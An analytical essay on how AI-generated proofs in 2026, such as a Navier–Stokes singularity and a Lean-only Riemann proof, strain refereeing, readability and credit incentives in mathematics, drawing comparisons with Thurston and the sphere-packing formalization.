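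The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for this work. It points out that the advisory group from which OpenAI claimed legitimacy began its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Consent matters here partly because, although OpenAI paid for the computing, experts have to find the time to check, explain, referee and absorb the results.

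Volunteers have begun to rewrite and discuss AI-generated papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians to rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and incompletely referenced. MathHelm (2026) offers a place to discuss AI-generated papers. Before the release, Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, had announced a site where mathematicians could examine, correct and attribute AI proofs, because he doubted that existing forms of publication were designed for them. Such projects do little to ease the bottleneck if they draw on the same experts who already referee for journals. Nellore and colleagues also invited students and enthusiasts, who could add readers and learn from the rewriting.

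Even a few problems can create a lot of checking. First Proof's first round had only ten, but within days claimed solutions filled the organisers' inboxes and social media pages, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Hundreds of people joined an online discussion, many with supposed proofs from ChatGPT and other models. Anyone with access to a model can now attempt a famous problem, and somebody has to check which attempts are correct.

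### Preprint servers and journals

Most new mathematics reaches other mathematicians through arXiv. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is of scholarly interest, but they don't referee it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and about 40 per cent a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

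On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with at most three active at a time. Boboris called this a stopgap. She explained that before AI, people faced a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went well above it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

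arXiv's cap of two submissions a month is easy to avoid because it applies to the person who submits. Papers submitted by a co-author do not count, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Rejected submissions do count, which gives authors a reason not to use one of their two monthly submissions on a weak paper. But two a month is 24 papers a year, far more than most mathematicians write. A single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 papers on arXiv, but GitHub has no such limit.

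In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have slowed the growth, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

These totals cover every field on arXiv, so they are weak evidence about mathematics. The biologist Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold while the total doubled in two years, so other categories must have grown much more slowly on average. Mathematicians also seem to have used AI less in their writing than computer scientists. Liang et al. (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequency that language models had modified up to 9 per cent of the text in mathematics papers, compared with up to 22 per cent in computer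 science. The estimates were higher for short papers, crowded research areas and first authors who posted preprints more often.

A later study, described by NeuronFeed, ran a detector on 12,750 arXiv papers dated from 2021 to July 2026. The detector flagged 65 per cent of computer science papers as AI-written but only 0.7 per cent of mathematics papers, hardly more than the 0.4 per cent it flagged among those from before ChatGPT. It may fail on pages full of equations. Both studies also measure only who wrote the prose, so they would miss a proof that a mathematician got from a model and wrote up by hand.

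The best evidence of overload in mathematics itself comes from journals. Sargsyan announced that *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* would take no new submissions from 19 October to 8 November 2026, as part of a coordinated initiative with five other journals: *Bernoulli*, *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, *Electronic Journal of Probability*, *Electronic Communications in Probability* and the probability series of the *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. Sargsyan wrote that a rise in submissions, due largely to AI, was putting considerable pressure on editors and referees, but gave no figures.

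Authors could still send in revisions, and refereeing continued. *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* was to accept new papers again on 9 November. Its board planned to use the three weeks to review the journal's scope, its guidance on AI for authors and referees, and ways to handle the volume of submissions. Without such changes, a pause only postpones the work, because authors can hold their papers until the journal reopens. Still, editors want papers to publish and would not stop accepting them without good reason, and the fact that six journals acted together suggests that the problem was not limited to one badly run journal.

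### Poor papers and correct results

arXiv's complaint is mainly about papers that add little. Gault quotes it as seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of authors splitting one study into several articles, and more dense AI-written text. The server had tried other remedies before the cap. In 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established author to endorse them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors also risk a year's suspension for "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist or an instruction that the model left in the text.

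Such measures suit papers that nobody needs to read, because discarding one loses nothing. But a paper with a correct and original theorem may have genuine references and a Lean proof that compiles, and excluding it to shorten the queue would lose something of value. Avasthi objects to the cap on these grounds, arguing that it ties the amount of science on record to volunteer moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing. She is right that a fixed quota treats a good third paper worse than two poor ones. Lifting the cap would not give the moderators more time, however, so the queue would return unless arXiv changed how it screens papers.

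For correct results, the useful remedies are more readers and better ways to find the results worth reading. Poor papers add to the problem by taking up time that people could spend on good ones. The growth of arXiv is better evidence of the problem with poor papers, while OpenAI's release and the Erdős submissions are better evidence of the problem with proofs that may well be correct. The journals do not distinguish between the two problems in their announcement.

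Correct results could also come from paper mills, which now sell fake research. These mills account for at least 2 per cent of submissions across the sciences, according to a study cited in *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Dolores-Cuenca imagines a company that trains one model to recognise important mathematical questions and runs other models on thousands of them. Even if only a small percentage of attempts succeed, the company can use a formal check to pick out the correct proofs and sell each one to a mathematician who wants a publication.

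Journals have no step that would catch this. Referees check the paper, not whether its supposed author understands it, and a buyer can rewrite the text to defeat an AI detector. Asking the author to give a talk would be an unreliable test, since nerves, inexperience or an unfamiliar language may make an honest speaker do badly. Some experts Dolores-Cuenca asked thought such a mill was plausible within a few years and could not suggest how a journal would detect one.

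Dolores-Cuenca reports no case of this. But OpenAI's October release suggests that most of the technical requirements are already in place, at least for a company with a model as strong as OpenAI's. The model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted, at a cost many researchers could afford. A mathematician who replied to the post was untroubled by a program that "spits out useful science" and expected evaluation to rely less on publication records. The buyer's theorem would be as true as anyone else's, but the purchase would harm honest candidates for the same job and committees that took the paper as evidence of its author's ability.

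### Backlogs before AI

Mathematicians complained about publishing long before AI could prove theorems. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, recalls that it was already a regular topic among his French colleagues, and that Timothy Gowers was looking for a new model of publication in 2011. Goldman thinks mathematicians no longer need journals. If the system was already failing, AI may deserve less blame than it got from the journals that suspended submissions.

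The economics blogger paulgp looked at counts of preprints, working papers and journal submissions and found that almost all of them had been rising since well before AI. He argues that the number of economics papers on arXiv is not surging. He also points out that faster work need not mean more papers, because researchers may take more time off or use AI to drop weak ideas sooner. His data don't cover mathematics, but they are a reason not to assume that every field has grown like arXiv's AI category.

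Fire and Guestrin's citation counts suggest that most papers have always gone largely unread, but science has still advanced. Unread proofs are therefore not a loss in themselves, as long as people still find the few that matter. That is harder now because a solved problem is a weaker sign that someone had a new idea.

The older growth also differed in that more papers usually meant more people who could referee them, because a person had to write each paper. If every paper needs two referees, a mathematician who submits two papers a year has to review four for the system to stay in balance. If AI lets the same person submit ten, they have to review 20 in the same amount of time.

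## Correct proofs that people learn little from

Even with enough referees, a person can check every line of a proof, agree with all of it and learn almost nothing. Readers who want to use a proof need four things besides correctness: the main idea, a sense of which steps are hard, links to earlier work, and intermediate results that they can use elsewhere. The table of ten cases correctly proves the fifth-power rule but supplies none of these, while the proof from Fermat's theorem supplies all four in a few lines. Its main idea is to show that 2 and 5 both divide n⁵ − n. The hard step is Fermat's theorem, which connects the rule to earlier work and also applies to other primes.

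### Correctness and epistemic value

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do. They reject the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because a corresponding formal proof exists.

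They argue that correctness is not enough, because a correct theorem may be trivial or may concern structures that have no bearing on the rest of mathematics. They also think proving is valuable because of the work that surrounds it, such as finding definitions, making conjectures and developing techniques. They recall a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while they search for proofs.

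Some incorrect proofs have also been very valuable, such as Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890, but he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on the same method.

A defender of the Standard View could reply that Kempe's paper was valuable for its correct parts, which people could formalize. Weatherall and Wolfson also go too far when they conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. Even a bare proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contribute something to everyone whose theorems assume it. Their first argument doesn't apply to famous problems, because nobody doubts that these are interesting. If a correct proof of one has little value, the reason must be the proof itself or how people obtained it.

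### The race to a Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Most people who looked for one used computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead let an outside force act on the fluid and combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, or layers, into one with a singularity. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their force was too irregular for the prize problem, which requires a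 smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from several companies' AI models. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they planned to improve it before publishing.

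OpenAI started work on these problems late. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of them. The model ran as many agents, which were split into groups and could run code and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents produced a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

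A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

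OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, about 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge had published theirs. The two sides disagree about the events before that. Buckmaster told NPR that "so much circumstantial evidence" suggested OpenAI knew more about their approach than it had disclosed. He said the knowledge might have reached OpenAI's agents rather than its staff. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models for their unpublished work. Buckmaster also said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a rival.

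OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the two men's work before its release, or that it accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also says it contacted them to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, and it credits them with the Euler result that uses a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of trust, since many researchers use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

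Whoever is right about the data, the race for priority made the write-ups worse. Both sides had reason to expect more credit for publishing first than for publishing a clear explanation a month later. OpenAI published three days after its agents had finished. Buckmaster and Alpöge dropped their plan to rewrite their proofs before publishing. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", though he thought its introduction at least contained the key ideas.

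### What specialists made of the paper

OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR found few mathematicians who thought it was wrong, but several who called it virtually unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it did not show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea related to other areas. He expected it to help the field after "some serious re-writing", but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Buckmaster thought it was terribly written, although he is a competitor and not a neutral judge.

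The Lean version helps readers less than they might expect. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The check therefore establishes the theorem but not the steps in the paper, and a reader stuck on one of those steps may not find it in the Lean code. Another of Alpöge's results had a similar problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Phillip Engel wrote a note to streamline and clarify Alpöge's argument, and that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the First Proof organisers, said that the effort to digest the argument and connect it to the formal proof had "just begun".

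### What people have extracted since

Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, did much of the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano had asked for. They rewrote the first half of OpenAI's argument before the end of September in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), and finished in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026). The readable version runs to more than 280 pages across the two papers, much longer than the original.

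Their account makes the main idea fairly easy to describe. The proof starts from a vortex that narrows and spins faster as the time t approaches 1. Its top speed grows slightly faster than 1/√(1 − t). By itself, this vortex would need an outside force that becomes infinite at t = 1, because in a ring-shaped region around the axis it does not transport momentum at the rate the equations require.

The proof supplies the missing transport with pulses, which are small, rapid ripples in the velocity. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it transports depends on the product of two velocity components, which need not average to zero. Similarly, cos² x averages to ½ over a full cycle even though cos x averages to 0. Each pulse grows because neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, then decays because of viscosity.

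The hard part is getting the direction of the transport right. Scaling a pulse's strength by a factor *a* multiplies its transport by *a*², which is never negative, so scaling cannot reverse the transport. Two families of pulses can supply any transport in the wedge between their two directions, which Lei and Ren call a cone. The first half of the proof therefore has to shape the vortex so that the missing transport always lies inside the cone.

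Smaller errors remain after this step, and they may point in any direction. The proof handles them by adding a little to the existing pulses. Schematically, if w is an existing pulse and v a small addition, then

(w + v)² = w² + 2wv + v²

The middle term can be positive or negative, depending on v, so it can cancel an error in any direction. The last term is a new but smaller error. Repeating the correction makes the remaining error so small near the singularity that the outside force stays smooth.

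Lei and Ren also compare the pulses with convex integration, an established technique in which rapid oscillations produce a chosen average effect. They distinguish the proof from the approach Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa started, in which each layer of oscillation uses the flow built so far to amplify a finer one. This distinction supports OpenAI's statement that its proofs differ significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. It doesn't settle their dispute, since a hint about which version of the problem to attack could also have helped.

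Lei and Ren state the second half as a theorem about any background flow that meets a list of conditions, so another mathematician could try a different vortex without redoing the pulses. They also simplified parts of the argument and introduced a new linear model to explain the vortex's core. But they "claim no original mathematical contribution".

Others have also used the construction. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates its core to revisit an exact solution from 1998 for a different kind of flow. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026), written with help from GPT-6 Astra, studies the forces that produce such singularities. So NPR's headline was out of date within weeks. But it is still unknown how many specialists will learn the pulse method from Lei and Ren's papers, or solve anything new with it.

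### A proof that exists only in Lean

On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The same day, he and Buckmaster announced a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, which Williams notes is a stronger result than OpenAI's. A third result that day concerned the Euler equations. Torres reports that Tao ordered the three by how well people could digest them. The Euler proof was readable, the new Navier–Stokes proof was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

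People who looked at the Lean code could say which subjects it used but not how the argument worked. Tao's first impression was that it relied on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of proved and conjectured links between number theory and other fields. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code but left other mathematicians to explain its new ideas.

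Alpöge guided Claude for months, so he presumably knows some of the ideas in the proof, and people may learn more from talking to him than from reading the first million lines of code.

De Toffoli and Duede think the Riemann proof lacks what makes proofs special. A mathematician who reads an ordinary proof can see why the theorem holds without taking anyone's word for it. A proof can play this role only if people can understand and share it. They are right that the Riemann proof doesn't show people why the theorem is true, but they overstate the need for trust, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checkers without relying on Alpöge.

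On the same day, Torres writes, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil had to add a note that readers had reported problems, which they had found using AI models. For a short time, mathematicians had a certainly correct proof that nobody understood and a readable one that was probably wrong. If Weatherall and Wolfson are right, Masullo's draft could still be worth studying for its methods, as Kempe's paper was.

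### AI proofs that people have used

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model 'Disproved' a Famous Math Conjecture*, the mathematician Will Sawin received the proof from OpenAI one Friday night, spent the weekend on it, and by Monday had decided to write a paper that improved the result.

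In August, a research version of Claude produced a proof about the zeros of the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis. Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this proof seemed to provide one. When he found so little to learn from the Navier–Stokes paper a month later, it was therefore not because of a general dislike of AI proofs. Anthropic published the zeta function paper with a Lean version, a more concise informal note and the model's explanation of how it reached the result.

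The best example so far is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the results OpenAI released in October. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes are complex numbers whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis requires every real part to be exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that they all stay below some fixed number less than 1, and OpenAI's proof showed that none is greater than 7/8.

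Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but the AI's proof connected old ones in an unexpected way. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof used, had worked out much of it with colleagues within two weeks.

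Other papers soon built on the method. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's release. It feeds the bound of 7/8 back into the original argument to get a better bound, which makes a further improvement possible. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the method to relatives of the zeta function. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives a new proof. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author improved it.

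The number of follow-up papers is also a proxy for understanding, and AI wrote parts of some of these papers. A model can improve a bound by adjusting parameters even if its user understands little of the argument. Dunn could name the ingredients and say what was surprising about them, which is better evidence of understanding.

Alpöge's proof made the bound of 7/8 obsolete after about six weeks, because the full Riemann hypothesis implies it. If OpenAI had released only a checked statement, little would remain of its contribution. But number theorists still have the method, which they can explain and may be able to use on other problems.

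In these cases, unlike with the Riemann proof, people received an argument in words that a few experts could work through in days or weeks. With the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, those experts had invented some of the techniques themselves. The computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a similar advantage in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. An OpenAI model had proved a theorem that he left open in 2016, starting from where his own paper stopped. He could identify the starting point and guess which field the new techniques came from. He still needed time to digest the proof, though, and he found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

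The Navier–Stokes paper was also in English, but that wasn't enough to make it readable. It had no short note like Anthropic's to guide readers, and specialists worked for weeks before others had a readable version. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference mattered, and the more accessible proofs may have solved easier problems.

### Prose that hides the difficulty

Tao finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI-generated proofs close to flawless, but says the proofs often dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the most interesting steps, or even obscure them. Many also do not relate the result to earlier literature or give an overview that would help readers decide whether the proof is worth their time.

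Tao expects AI to get better at this, but warns that developers can overdo it. A proof can be "too slickly written", so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. A person who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces natural friction. They show readers where to slow down and pass on knowledge that experts rarely write down. He distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typing errors and poor organisation, which helps nobody. An AI system that polishes a text may remove both kinds.

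Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he had covered in notes as a frustrated young mathematician. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually sought them out. The example is less convincing than the general point, because Tao became one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, and other readers may have given up on Bourgain's papers and learned nothing. Nobody has tested whether students learn more from a rough proof than from a polished one.

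Authors could also give readers the same information without the friction by marking the hard steps and describing what they tried first. Lei and Ren do some of this when they explain why their vortex must satisfy the cone condition. An AI system could add such remarks too, but they would help only if they were accurate, and it may fail to mark a step that is easy for it but hard for people.

### How AI proofs cite earlier results

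In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for measurable differences between proofs by AI and by people. They had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few starting assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and the definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite. The researchers compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

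They measured the overlap between two proofs with the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of results cited in both proofs) / (number cited in at least one)

A value of 1 means the two proofs cite exactly the same results, and 0 means they share none. The average was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but about 0.37 between an Opus proof and Heath's. About 40 per cent of the AI citations were to foundations (definitions and starting assumptions), compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. The earlier theorems that the models did cite tended to be further from the proposition. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

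If this habit carries over to research, it could make proofs harder to learn from. When a proof cites a familiar theorem, readers can recognise it and move on. Readers have to check every step if the proof derives the same fact through a chain of smaller ones, and they may not notice that they already know the result.

However, the numbers overstate the difference. If Heath cites four theorems and a model cites the same four plus four definitions that Heath left implicit, the similarity is only 0.5, although the argument is the same. This seems to have happened often, because the instructions required models to list every result they used. In the final Opus proofs, 68 per cent followed Heath's reasoning at a different level of detail, 27 per cent took a different route and about 5 per cent had identical citations. Fable took a different route in 7 per cent of its proofs and Astra in 35 per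 cent, so the newer models did not become steadily less like Euclid.

The study also doesn't compare people with each other. Two modern mathematicians who proved Euclid's propositions independently might agree with each other no more than the models agreed with Heath. The figure of 0.68 comes from repeated runs of one model, which would probably be similar anyway. However, Li and colleagues found that different models also tended to agree more with each other than with Heath.

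Different routes became more common as the propositions got harder, which is the result most relevant to research. They made up 10 per cent of Opus's proofs where Heath's proof was shortest, and 69 per cent where it was longest. But Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to learn from the proofs, so the study cannot show that the AI versions teach less. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof shows that a research proof by AI can rely heavily on established techniques.

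### Whether it is too early to judge

Breakthroughs by people have also taken years to digest. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument for the theorem about fifth-degree equations that Abel later proved in six pages. Ruffini's argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored his work. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not publish full expositions until 2006. By that standard, a verdict on the Navier–Stokes paper or the Riemann proof after two weeks is weak evidence of what people will eventually learn from it.

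This reply is correct about the long run, and Maynard and Gómez-Serrano both limited their comments to what the paper had taught people so far. Lei and Ren's papers show how quickly such comments can become outdated. The 17 million lines of Lean may also contain an argument that someone can state in a few hundred pages, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

Perelman, however, understood his proof when he posted it, and in spring 2003 he travelled to the United States to lecture on it and answer questions. Lei and Ren had to reconstruct the ideas from a text that 10,000 agents had produced in four days. When such a proof is finished, no person understands it yet, and none will unless someone decides to do that work.

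The early verdicts therefore show that a solved problem has become a worse sign of present understanding, but not whether understanding is growing more slowly than it would have without AI. Better evidence on that will come from what number theorists do with the Riemann proof. If they still cite the theorem several years from now without using any of the ideas behind it, the comparison with Perelman will look much weaker.

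## How a first proof can end work on a problem

Working out the ideas in the Riemann proof may take years, and whoever does it will not be credited with proving the Riemann hypothesis. Under the rule of priority, most of the credit for a theorem goes to its first proof, even if hardly anyone can follow it. A mathematician who develops a theory around a conjecture usually expects to be rewarded for the proof at the end. If somebody else publishes an unexplained proof, the mathematician loses that reward but still has most of the work to do.

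### Credit and effort

Take a mathematician who would need ten months to develop the ideas that settle a conjecture. The figures here are invented. She would happily spend four months on the work for its own sake. The credit for the first proof is worth another eight months of effort to her, and the credit for explaining the ideas is worth one. She starts if

enjoyment + credit ≥ effort

| | Enjoyment | Credit | Effort | Does she start? |
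|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved the conjecture | 4 | 8 + 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Somebody has published an opaque proof | 4 | 1 | 10 | No |
| Somebody has published a clear proof | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

If someone else publishes the first proof, a mathematician working on the same problem loses as much credit whether that proof is clear or opaque. But a clear proof also saves her effort, because she can learn the ideas in three months instead of spending ten months finding them herself.

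She may even give up before any proof exists. If she thinks an AI company has a 50% chance of getting there first, the expected credit for priority falls from eight months to four. The total is then nine months, less than the ten months of work required.

Explaining a result earns more credit when the result is famous. Lei and Ren rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof by November, although they claimed no original contribution, and people will probably compete to explain the Riemann proof. Few of the other theorems that OpenAI released in October are famous enough to attract that effort. The loss of incentive will therefore probably matter most for results that are interesting but not famous.

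Thurston thought the emphasis on credit for theorems slowed mathematics. He compared a group of mathematicians to a football team, where one or two people score but nobody judges the others only by how many goals they score. Whoever proves a theorem relies on ideas that colleagues have shared, and those colleagues then have to absorb and use the result. Jaffe and Quinn granted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but thought he had steered the discussion away from their main concerns, honest claims and written proofs.

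### Two fields that Thurston changed

Thurston's evidence came largely from his own career. He first worked on foliations, as a graduate student. A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together locally like the pages of a book, although the layers may curve and wind around each other. Several groups of mathematicians were already interested in the subject. He soon proved dramatic theorems, including a criterion for which spaces have a foliation, and found results faster than he could write them up. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that he won the Oswald Veblen Geometry Prize for this work in 1976.

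Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Thurston heard that mathematicians were advising each other not to go into foliations because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and he moved on too. He thought that many interesting questions remained and were probably approachable, and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on foliations. By 1994, in his view, few mathematicians understood anything close to what specialists had known at the field's height.

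He gave two reasons, one about effort and one about credit. His papers were hard to learn from because he wrote for readers who shared his background, and in such a young field few did. Some of his hints were cryptic, such as the remark that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also assumed that people mainly wanted answers, but he later concluded that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit.

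*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses the story to argue that mathematicians choose problems only if they feel sure of a "contact of minds" with an audience. If so, departures could lead to more departures, because each one leaves a smaller audience for those who stay.

Thurston approached his next subject, three-manifolds, differently. A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may have a different overall shape. He conjectured that every three-manifold can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. His methods relied on hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then regarded as an obscure side branch.

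He therefore put most of his effort into teaching people the background. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring but that a seminar could spend three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while the reverse was true of other parts.

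Thurston was also slow to state or publish all the theorems he could prove, which left others room to earn credit. Some of them found their own proofs of his theorem on Haken manifolds, and the concepts they developed led to further mathematics. By 1994 the field was thriving. Thurston's early success did not stop others from working on the full conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later proved by a very different method.

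The comparison involves one mathematician in two different sets of circumstances. Three-manifolds may have been the richer subject. Thurston was also already successful enough not to need more credit, whereas a young mathematician who held back a theorem could lose a career. His account is not neutral, since he was defending his own handling of the three-manifold proof. Jaffe and Quinn thought the lack of a full published version had hindered many researchers rather than drawing them in. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, warn against drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations from famous mathematicians, and Thurston's essay is their main example. The essay is good evidence that a burst of proofs can empty a field of researchers, but not of how often this happens.

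No AI was involved in either episode. The study of foliations lost people because Thurston proved theorems faster than others could learn from them. He heard about the effect from colleagues and changed how he worked, but a company that releases hundreds of results across most of mathematics might never find out that students had stopped entering one of the fields.

### The sphere-packing dispute

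A similar conflict over credit arose in early 2026 among people who formalize proofs. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal spheres in eight-dimensional space is denser than one based on a highly symmetric grid called the E8 lattice. The spheres in that arrangement fill about a quarter of the space. She and four colleagues then solved the problem in 24 dimensions, and she won a Fields Medal in 2022.

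In early 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize her proof for eight dimensions. According to the Sphere Packing Project's history, the idea was for him to learn the mathematics from its inventor. They wrote a blueprint, a detailed outline that divides a proof into small tasks, and opened the project to volunteers in June 2025. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a readable, maintainable and reusable formal proof, with tools that would help later work in related areas.

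That autumn, AI companies offered to help, and the team welcomed them. A start-up called Math, Inc. showed that its system Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the code, including a calculation the volunteers had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped writing. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. The work had taken five days. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, which brought the total to about 200,000 lines of Lean.

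*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes how alarmed Hariharan, Avigad's doctoral student, was by the news. A colleague of Avigad's called what the company had done "drive-by proving". Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considered the formal proof nearly worthless on its own. The volunteers had wanted to understand her results better and build a library for others. They feared that the company would declare the project done, which would remove any incentive to revise the code.

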